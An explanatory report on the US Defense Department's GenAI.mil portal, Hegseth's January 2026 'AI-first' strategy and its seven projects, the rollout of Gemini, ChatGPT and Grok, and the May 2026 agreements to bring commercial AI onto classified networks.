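# GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

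## What GenAI.mil is and who runs it

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's official website for generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images in response to plain-language requests. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors use it to reach commercial AI models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT from their work computers. The department opened it to a workforce of about three million on 9 December 2025. A month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military that includes GenAI.mil among its seven flagship projects. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies to bring their AI onto its classified networks too.

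In 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but only an act of Congress can change the official name, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Government releases now use the new name, while much of the press still uses the old one. The department is also called "the Pentagon", after its headquarters.

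### Networks and Impact Levels

The military keeps its data on separate networks by how secret it is. Routine work runs on NIPRNet, which is unclassified. Secret information stays on SIPRNet and top secret information on JWICS. The department also uses Impact Levels to set what data a cloud system may hold.

| Impact Level | What a cloud system at this level may hold | Matching network |
| --- | --- | --- |
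| IL5 | Sensitive unclassified data | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Information classified up to secret | SIPRNet |
| IL7 | The most restricted data (a semi-official label) | Networks above secret, such as JWICS |

GenAI.mil opened at IL5, and every model added since has come in at that level. The data at this level is mostly controlled unclassified information (CUI), which Oliverio (2026) describes in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* as sensitive material that needs specific safeguards but is not classified. The agreements of May 2026 cover two higher levels, IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

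When Google's AI agents arrived in March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office is responsible for the platform, said the rollout was starting with unclassified networks because most users are on them. Classified and top secret networks would follow, he said in the interview for Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Some headquarters, however, rely much less on unclassified networks than the workforce as a whole. An official named Moore at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, told TechTarget that her team did nearly all its work on SIPRNet, a classified network without access to the open internet. She compared it to "a barren wasteland". A team like hers could use an IL5 chatbot for little of its work.

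### The tools that came before

The department had chatbots before GenAI.mil. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to look for uses of generative AI and identify their dangers. The armed services also built their own tools. The most popular was NIPRGPT, named after the department's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it in Rome, New York, and the Air Force released it in June 2024. The lab described it as an "experimental bridge" for staff to use while commercial products went through military security checks. Leaders also worried that without it troops would paste sensitive data into public chatbots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

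The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on, though they reportedly included customized versions of Gemini and of Anthropic's Claude. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*) that it was a set of commercial tools that industry and the laboratory had integrated. So the government's "in-house" contribution was probably more the secure setting than the AI itself.

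The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT in 2024. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* describes a team of three active-duty service members, four contract software developers and a contracted technical lead. Unlike NIPRGPT, CamoGPT had a version on the secret network. In October 2024 the Marine Corps offered its people both tools. Its announcement, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), lists saved chats, PDF and Word uploads, and answers drawn from documents, all features familiar to GenAI.mil users. It suggests using the tools for award write-ups, weekly situation reports and difficult emails, and warns that the results may be "entirely incorrect".

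By 2025 there were several such tools, and they were not integrated. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks that April, citing cybersecurity and data governance, and then opened an Enterprise LLM Workspace (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* credits the technology to an outside company, Ask Sage. The Coast Guard had a custom platform called Ask Hamilton.

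After GenAI.mil gave everyone a single site, the services handled their existing AI tools differently. The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, months ahead of plan. More than 700,000 people had used it by then. Users got three weeks' notice and no export tool, so they had to copy out by hand any important material stored only there. The Marine Corps also moved away from its older products. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reported that the Army kept both of its tools, with CamoGPT becoming a research project again, and that the Coast Guard kept improving Ask Hamilton while also using GenAI.mil. By March 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform for office work, according to Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, in *Gemini for Government*.

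### The launch

Staff who logged in on 9 December saw a pop-up with a GenAI.mil logo, a quotation about victory and innovation, a link, and the line "I want YOU to use AI." One senior Army official told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to the Pentagon's own news service (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*).

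Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to say he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work "immediately", which amounted to an order. Posters also went up in the Pentagon showing him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam.

Training lagged behind the order. The Department of War's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), promised free training for all employees, but more than a week later DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal course, only a ban on uploading personal data. Training had improved by September 2026, when staff could take live or recorded sessions on each model, Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In July, an Air Force captain from the CDAO was in Hawaii teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents.

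### Which models arrived, and when

For almost nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Google's models. It launched with Gemini for Government, and a menu on the site listed OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as coming soon. All four companies already held contracts with the department.

Grok launched on GenAI.mil months later than planned. The Department of War signed an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025 and set a target of early 2026 in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In a January speech carried by Air University, Hegseth said Grok would go live that month. It launched on 31 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, and by then its supplier was listed as Starshield AI.

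One conflicting account comes from Breaking Defense (2026), which wrote in February that Claude was the only one of the four models not yet available on the platform. That would put both Grok and ChatGPT there half a year early. It cannot be right for ChatGPT, because work on a version fit for CUI only began that month. The reporter most likely assumed that the models the department had announced were already available.

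Preparing and testing ChatGPT for military use took from February to the end of August. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment the model runs in, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

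New versions of models already on the platform come faster. The department added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash on 27 April 2026, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026). Users had already been trying 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The department never added Claude, because it and Anthropic fell out over the limits the company wanted in its contract. As of early December 2026, the line-up still appears to be Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

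### What a user can do

Users pick a model and chat with it. They can also upload files and ask about them, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. A supply sergeant who asks about a regulation can therefore get an answer based on the regulation itself, rather than only on what the model learned in training.

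Gemini can also draw on the web through Google Search. The Department of War says this makes answers reliable and reduces "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce in a confident tone. But a defense official who knew the older tools told DefenseScoop that Gemini pulled in stored web pages unless the user switched the feature off, which few beginners would know to do, and that this was "catastrophic for accuracy". For general questions, using the web is better than relying on the model's memory alone, and Google reportedly puts citation markers beside the text it takes from the web so a careful reader can check it. The official was concerned with military documents, where a stray web page does real harm because every source has to be verifiable.

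Since 10 March 2026, users have been able to build agents, AI assistants that carry out a task in several steps, with Google's Agent Designer. They don't need to program. They describe a repetitive job in ordinary language, and the tool creates an assistant that colleagues can also use. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests uses such as writing reports after an exercise or operation, drafting memos based on sensitive images, and building small apps to analyze financial data. Kelly's more modest suggestions are preparing reading material ahead of a meeting, listing action items after a call, and breaking a large project down into a checklist.

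The two newer models have many of the same features. ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular purpose), and the Department of War says in a release that more features will follow. Grok lets users choose a fast or an expert mode, or leave the choice to the software, and it stores reusable "playbooks", according to the department's announcement of the model. One defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working on text.

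In GenAI.mil's first days, an infantry corporal told DefenseScoop how he had used it for an ordinary task, writing standard operating procedures, which are the instructions for a unit's routine jobs. He drafted an outline, then told the model which content he wanted and exactly what the document had to achieve. The model helped him write the full procedures, including points he had not thought of. He then proofread everything and checked the facts, a step he stressed to others because the model gets things wrong. His whole company benefited from the result, and his superiors praised it.

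A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans had less success. The plans were usable, but they lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and included some generic filler. The corporal had supplied the structure and purpose himself, which may explain much of the difference. Uploading the manual is the obvious thing to try for the missing terms.

### What it cannot do

Users may not put classified information into GenAI.mil, and the early guidance also barred personal data. The platform is not a weapons or targeting system. Speaking on background, officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat. OpenAI has given the practical reason that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a great deal of computing power, and troops in combat may have neither. But the department's wider position is that it may use the AI products it buys as it likes.

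GenAI.mil uses separate versions of these chatbots, not the public ones. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers build a separate environment for each model because controlled unclassified information (CUI) cannot go onto a commercial model, and that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside its environment. Many early users did not know how the site handled their data. Several asked DefenseScoop who could see their questions and whether the companies would train future models on them.

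### Who is in charge

Hegseth is at the top and ordered the use of the platform. Below him is Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office holds the portfolio. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit in that office, built GenAI.mil. The CDAO runs it and works with Google on training sessions and office hours. Its GenAI.mil Task Force helps individual units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, change how they work, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

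Cameron Stanley has led the CDAO since January 2026. According to his official biography, the CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*, he was chief of Project Maven, the department's pathfinder program for getting AI to troops quickly, in 2021 and 2022. He then spent two years as chief data officer to the under secretary for intelligence and security. He came to the CDAO from Amazon Web Services, where he led work on national security. The company is part of the May 2026 agreements.

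The CDAO may have a new name. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported on 18 November that it had become the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address, after Trump directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Nearly everything on record about GenAI.mil predates the change and uses the name CDAO.

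## What Hegseth's January 2026 strategy orders

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, setting out his plan for an "AI-first" military. It is addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, the directors of defense agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations (Department of War, 2026). It became public on 12 January, when Hegseth gave a speech about it at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, gives the same release date and links to the official copy on the Pentagon's media site.

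The department issued two other memos on 9 January, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) treats all three as one coordinated package. One memo reorganizes Advana, the department's data analytics system, around a new War Data Platform meant to give AI developers standard, secure access to data. The memo also sets up a separate financial management service to make the department easier to audit. The other memo covers how the military brings in new technology and leaves program offices responsible for delivering that technology, according to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026).

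### What "AI-first" means

Hegseth defines "AI-first" on the last page of the strategy. Becoming AI-first, he writes, "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". Staff have to imagine how they would have designed a process, tactic or operational concept if current AI had existed at the time, then rebuild it that way.

A headquarters might, for example, report on its units' supplies every morning by having each unit send an email and an officer condense the emails into slides. Adding AI to this routine would mean letting a chatbot write the slides. An AI-first redesign would start from what the commander needs to know, and might replace both the emails and the slides with an agent that reads the supply records directly and answers questions at any hour.

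Much of what people do on GenAI.mil falls short of this definition. If a chatbot helps someone draft a memo or prepare for a meeting, the memo and the meeting remain. The same goes for filling out travel forms, a use for ChatGPT Mil that a person familiar with OpenAI's work suggested to Vincent. Officials also use the phrase more loosely than Hegseth does in his memo. One described it as a mentality that would change how the military fights, thinks and organizes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

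### The seven projects

Hegseth chose seven Pace-Setting Projects to show the rest of the department how fast he wants it to move. Each has a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organization, and its team has to show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. The projects are also meant to build up resources that every AI program needs, such as data and computing power. The memo describes each in about one sentence made up mostly of jargon.

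Three of the projects are about fighting:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology developers, who compete to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. The department's own summary, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, mentions AI-powered swarms, presumably of drones.
- Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders manage battles and make decisions. Its scope runs from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
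- Ender's Foundry improves simulations and passes lessons between them, the people developing new systems and the forces in the field. The name presumably comes from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which children train for a space war in simulators.

Two more belong to intelligence:

- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, such as details of an enemy's equipment, into weapons "in hours not years". That may be realistic for a software change, such as retuning a jammer to block a new enemy radio, but it can't be for a new missile.
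- Project Grant is the hardest to interpret. Hegseth wants deterrence to move from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He seems to mean that the military should vary what its forces do and measure how an opponent reacts, instead of stationing them somewhere and guessing at the effect.

The last two projects are for the department's everyday business. The sixth, GenAI.mil, is meant to give all three million personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". The seventh, Enterprise Agents, is meant to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work.

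GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth signed the memo, and it is the only one of the seven that the whole workforce can use. But it has not yet become the platform he described. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the Department of War's press release for the strategy, promised access at IL5 "and above". Almost eight months later, Oliverio reported that GenAI.mil was still at IL5 and that the department was developing its classified AI separately.

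### How the orders work

Hegseth's orders cover new models, internal rules, data, funding and contracts. Most of the orders give the CDAO or Michael's office new powers over the rest of the department.

In the order that matters most to GenAI.mil users, Hegseth tells the CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies that lets the department deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He writes that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He also makes deployment speed a primary criterion for future model purchases, so a company that can't keep up could lose business.

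A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under Michael to deal with rules that slow work down. It can waive the department's own instructions and procedures, and any other requirement that does not come from a statute, but not the laws that regulate parts of contracting and weapons testing. It can refer other obstacles to higher officials for a quick decision. In his speech, carried by Air University, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the same powers in the same office, which appears to be this board.

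One obstacle he names is the authorization to operate, the security approval a system needs before it can run on a department network. He wants more "reciprocity", where one office accepts an approval another has already granted instead of repeating the checks. This could save a lot of time without lowering the standard, provided the first check was thorough and the second network is similar. The same reasoning does not apply to waiving a test altogether, which the board may also be able to do where the law does not require the test.

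The strategy lets the CDAO direct the release of any department data to people with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify itself to Michael, who either resolves the matter or takes it to the deputy secretary. Michael's office is also responsible for GenAI.mil, so he has a stake in disputes over data the platform needs. Hegseth complains that the military has two decades of operational data but leaves much of it stuck in separate programs and databases.

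The strategy requires the CDAO to track how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use AI systems, and how the systems affect missions. Future funding and decisions to retire a tool are to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth compares this to a market, in which small teams compete and the tools that work attract money. But usage is much easier to count than impact. Hegseth had also told the whole workforce to log in to GenAI.mil a month earlier, so its user numbers partly reflect compliance with that instruction.

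The department has already retired some older tools in favor of GenAI.mil. In June the CDAO announced the end of GAMECHANGER, an application for searching the department's policies. Users were to get a trial version of policy search on GenAI.mil on 26 June, the day GAMECHANGER closed, and the full version later in the summer. Nothing in the announcement indicates that usage figures drove the decision.

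Hegseth also wants AI in training and planning. Each service chief and combatant commander must appoint an AI Integration Lead, and a senior official on the Joint Staff reports to Hegseth every quarter on how the services are changing the way they fight. If an exercise does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems, the department's cost assessment director reviews its funding. This gives commanders a strong reason to include AI, whether or not it helps with what they are practicing.

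Program managers buying AI must require modular designs, with documented connections that let another company add its product without help from the main contractor. GenAI.mil follows the same idea by offering several companies' models. Hegseth also wants more computing power, and said in his speech that the department would build data centers on military land.

The last group of orders concerns what the models will and won't do. Hegseth bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and tells the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity, though he doesn't say what they should measure. He also requires contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language, so that suppliers can't add their own limits. The department's dispute with Anthropic was over such limits.

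### Which deadlines the department met

| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Each service, combatant command and agency names at least three projects to follow the seven | 8 February 2026 |
| Services and agencies deliver their data catalogs to the CDAO | 8 February 2026 |
| Service chiefs and combatant commanders appoint AI Integration Leads | 8 February 2026 |
| The CDAO defines measures of deployment speed (date set in the speech) | 11 February 2026 |
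| Services and agencies submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent | 10 March 2026 |
| The CDAO sets benchmarks for model objectivity | 9 April 2026 |
| Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language | 8 July 2026 |
| The seven projects give their first demonstrations to users | 9 July 2026 |

The department appears not to have said publicly which of these deadlines it met. It may still have met them, since offices can submit a data catalog or appoint an AI lead without announcing it, and the monthly progress reports are internal. Hegseth presents the program as an example of transparent measurement, but outsiders can check very little of it.

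GenAI.mil met the July deadline for a first demonstration, because people had been using it since December. Enterprise Agents probably did too, if the department counts Agent Designer, the tool that has let GenAI.mil users build agents since March. These agents already have authorization to operate at IL5, according to Nextgov.

Agent Network has shown one possible sign of progress. In late June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a system that sounds much like the project, but nothing public confirms that it belongs to Agent Network. There is even less public evidence of progress on the other four projects. In September, the CDAO's website still described all seven in almost the same words as the January strategy and listed no results. It named the directors of Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform but no leader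 for any of the seven, although one accountable leader per project is central to the plan. It listed Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, as overseeing them as a group.

By 30 June the department was recruiting young technologists for two-year terms in a program called "War Force" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). It is unclear whether the program grew out of the hiring plans due in March.

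OpenAI announced its GenAI.mil partnership on 9 February and said it would support all lawful uses (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). This was five months before the 8 July deadline for including "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. One company's acceptance doesn't show that every contract had the language by then.

### The 30-day rule in practice

ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August 2026, 203 days after OpenAI announced the partnership. In June, an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov. Grok also arrived on 31 August, seven months later than Hegseth had promised.

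Those delays are embarrassing for a strategy built on speed, but they don't directly test the 30-day rule. The rule counts from a model's public release, while the 203 days count from the announcement of a partnership. Most of that time presumably went into the security work for a new supplier, which the department should not have to repeat in full for each new version. The first approval was slow even with orders from the top to hurry, but testing the rule requires comparing the version on the platform with what the public could use at the time.

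| Model | Public release | Arrival on GenAI.mil | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 (preview) | 27 April 2026, after several weeks in preview | 67 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | Not yet there on 31 August 2026 | More than 53 days |
| Grok for Government | Version not disclosed | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil users would start on GPT-5.4 and "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra. That put them two versions behind at launch, because GPT-5.5 had come out in between. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 9 July, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* (Polinder, 2026), so the department would have needed to deploy it by 8 August to meet the 30-day limit.

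Even the promised upgrade, Terra, was not OpenAI's best model. Vincent's source called it the company's "most advanced model", but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Terra as a balanced model for everyday work. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost. That could make it a sensible choice for three million people who mostly need help with documents, but it falls short of Hegseth's demand for the "latest and greatest" models.

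Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer test, because Google already had a working product on the platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* dates the model's public preview to 19 February. The model reached GenAI.mil 67 days later, more than twice the limit. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, praised the company's speed, telling Nextgov that GenAI.mil users were getting the model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. Eight weeks is still nearly double the limit Hegseth set.

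The 30 days ran out on 21 March, about five weeks before the full rollout. If the weeks of preview access on GenAI.mil count as deployment, the department may have come close to meeting the deadline or even met it. One reason to count them is that the version Google released in February was also a preview. But Hegseth wants the latest models deployed across all levels of the force, and a trial for some users only weakly satisfies that.

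The Department of War called Grok's launch a "major milestone" of the strategy but did not name the model version, so outsiders cannot tell how old that version was.

On this evidence, the department had not shown by the end of August that it could meet the 30-day rule for any of its three suppliers. If security testing starts only when a model is released to the public, testers have very little time. The department could ask companies for early access to new models so that testing can start sooner. It could also approve a secure environment once and then check only what each new model changes. Dahut says that Google can get approvals faster than its competitors because it secures its ordinary commercial cloud with software, while others run physically separate data centers for the government. She has a product to sell, but if she is right, the rule gives Google an advantage in future contracts.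 The remaining option is to test less, which Hegseth may accept, since he writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

### What is new compared with earlier strategies

The department published its first AI strategy on 12 February 2019, a day after a White House executive order on the subject, according to the DoD CIO's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). Hegseth's memo also builds on an executive order, Trump's on AI dominance, but differs in form mainly by being more specific. GovWin IQ's market analysis *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026) notes that most strategies offer a broad vision, while this one asks for near-term results that the department can measure.

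Some of the orders repeat earlier ones. Hegseth acknowledges that a department memo of May 2021 already demanded data catalogs, which suggests that the first order did not work very well. He has added a 30-day deadline and given the CDAO more power to get the data from offices that refuse.

Hegseth's approach to generative AI is a bigger change. In 2023 the department asked Task Force Lima to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the technology, according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). Three of those four verbs are about checking and advising. Under Hegseth, the department gives people the tools first and learns from how they use them. He wants feedback "within days not years" and expects some projects to fail.

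In his speech, Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law, and he dismissed "equitable AI" as a thing of the past. Under the memo, the CDAO must bring all AI policy into line with the new approach. In 2022, the Pentagon chose an office to oversee the responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that this office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, as reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

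## The May 2026 agreements and the move to classified networks

In his strategy, Hegseth promises leading AI models at every classification level. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on its classified networks. A few hours later Michael's office posted on X that Oracle had joined them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight companies.

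The companies are to "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6, for secret data, and IL7, for the most restricted systems. The department expects the AI to help staff combine data, understand what is happening in an operation and make decisions, but its release gives no example of a task. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the Pentagon "a world of paper" and said she expects the models to help with reading packets, rigid forms and talking points. This is much the same office work that people already do on GenAI.mil, but with secret material. Kahn considers the move to classified networks necessary and long overdue.

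### What each company supplies

Michael told CNBC that the department had signed up makers of proprietary models, makers of open-source models and infrastructure companies. The maker of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps control of it and charges customers to use it. The maker of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Infrastructure companies provide the servers. The department's release does not list each company's role, so the table below is based on Michael's remarks, press reports and each company's main business.

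| Company | Main contribution | Position before the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Closed models (ChatGPT) | Announced a deal for classified use around the start of March |
| Google | Closed models (Gemini) | Had just signed a deal for classified use, according to press reports that week |
| SpaceX | Closed models (probably Grok) | xAI, the company behind Grok, already had a deal for classified use |
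| NVIDIA | Open models and chips | New to classified work |
| Reflection | Open models | New to classified work |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Long-standing classified work |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Long-standing classified work, including hosting Claude |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | Not stated |

The categories overlap. Google also runs a large cloud business, for example, and Microsoft and Amazon build models of their own.

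The release lists SpaceX rather than xAI, but SpaceX's part of the deal is very likely Grok. Elon Musk is behind both companies, and Starshield AI, which supplies Grok on GenAI.mil, shares its name with SpaceX's satellite service for governments. Michael also said in September that military users had tried Grok on a classified system.

Reflection is the least known of the eight. The startup raised $2 billion in October 2025, and its investors include 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). NVIDIA has also invested in Reflection, so the two suppliers of open models are not fully independent of each other.

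The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* notes that Michael has described open models as an "American alternative" to China's. Open models would also protect the department if it fell out with another supplier, because once the department has a copy of the weights, the company can't take the model back or change how it behaves. But open models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones, which is a good reason to buy both.

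### What the announcement left out

The department did not say when the models would be available, which versions it would get or how much it would pay, if anything. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The article does not identify which were which.

It is also unclear how many of the companies had security approval. Breaking Defense wrote that all eight companies' AI was now approved for IL6 and IL7. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization or some were on a faster path to it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions. DefenseScoop's caution is probably warranted, because the release mentions agreements to deploy AI but no completed approvals, and a company still negotiating its contract is unlikely to have finished its security review.

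Several of the deals predated the announcement. OpenAI confirmed to the Associated Press that its agreement was the one it made public in early March. Google and xAI also already had deals for classified use, according to the Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, which carried an early Reuters report. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and the Associated Press could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. The clearest newcomers were NVIDIA and Reflection. For the rest, the department seems to have gathered existing or nearly finished deals into one announcement at a time when it wanted to show it could do without Anthropic.

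### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

When someone uses ChatGPT at home, each question goes over the internet to a data center, where the model generates the answer. This can't work on SIPRNet or JWICS, because the department isolates them from the internet, so a copy of the model has to run on servers inside the classified environment.

AI companies usually need partners to get their models onto classified networks. Claude reached them through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services, which provided the cloud, and Palantir, a defense software company that ran the secure platform on top of it. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most closely guarded secrets*, German (2026) compares such partners to the radios and runways that a new warplane needs. The May list includes cloud companies because a model from a company like OpenAI still needs approved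 servers to run on.

Those servers need enough chips, and a classified network can use only the capacity installed inside it, while a public cloud can shift spare capacity between customers. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September that computing capacity worried him, both in the department and across the industry. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that he wants staff to use models of the right size for each job. Stanley was speaking about AI in general, but the shortage is probably worse on classified networks, where each separate environment needs its own machines.

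Next, security reviewers must approve the model and the software around it before either may handle classified data. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Approval should go faster if the model runs in a cloud that has already passed review, because the reviewers can then concentrate on what is new.

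At this point the model can answer general questions, but it has no classified information. Training it on classified files would fix that, but it would also undermine the rule that people see only the secrets they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. If the model had been trained on all the agency's information, that analyst could ask it for the real names of US agents in Asia.

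Engineers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind file uploads on GenAI.mil, with tighter controls. They put classified documents into separate libraries, and each user can search only the libraries that match their clearance and job. If the Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds the relevant reports in her library and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. If she asks about Chinese weapons, the software finds nothing, because her library has no documents about them. Many of these systems erase the session afterward. The model's weights don't change, so it can't repeat the reports to someone else later.

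Several smaller companies work on parts of this. Unstructured converts files, including unusual classified formats, into text that the software can search. Arize AI tests the systems for errors and false answers. Ask Sage, whose technology the Army uses, sells the interface where people type their questions. 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies subscribe to it. The controls depend on the permissions on each library, so if someone files a report in the wrong library, the model will quote it to people who should not see it.

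A company can replace a model on the internet overnight, but on an isolated network someone has to bring in the new version as files, usually on a physical disk or through a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Security staff scan the files, and testers then check that the new version works with everything connected to it. These steps make Hegseth's 30-day rule harder to meet on SIPRNet than on GenAI.mil.

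Working on classified networks requires a security clearance. An engineer without one can't enter the server room or read an error log that contains classified queries. AI companies must either hire cleared engineers or leave much of the maintenance to a host such as Palantir. This probably favors companies like Amazon and Microsoft, which have employed cleared staff for years, over a startup like Reflection.

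### Whether approval has become faster

Reuters reported on the day of the announcement that the military had cut the time to bring a new AI company onto secret and top secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months. If so, this would be one of the largest practical results of Hegseth's push for speed. But Reuters attributes the claim to newer AI companies, which have an interest in saying that the military is open to newcomers. The department's release did not include the figure, and nobody appears to have published start and end dates for any approval that would confirm it.

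The timing is also a reason for some caution about the quoted three months. The companies said the process had sped up since the break with Anthropic on 27 February, but only nine weeks had passed by 1 May. Any company that started after the break and had already finished would have needed less than three months. The others must have started earlier or been estimating how long the rest of the process would take.

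OpenAI's timeline provides a rough check. The company announced its classified deal within hours of the break, according to Scientific American. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. On 10 September, Michael said that one major classified system had switched "months ago". If that means July or earlier, the new models took at most about five months to go from deal to regular use, unless the companies had done some of the work before the deal. The department has therefore probably cut the time to well below 18 months, though the evidence for less than three is weak.

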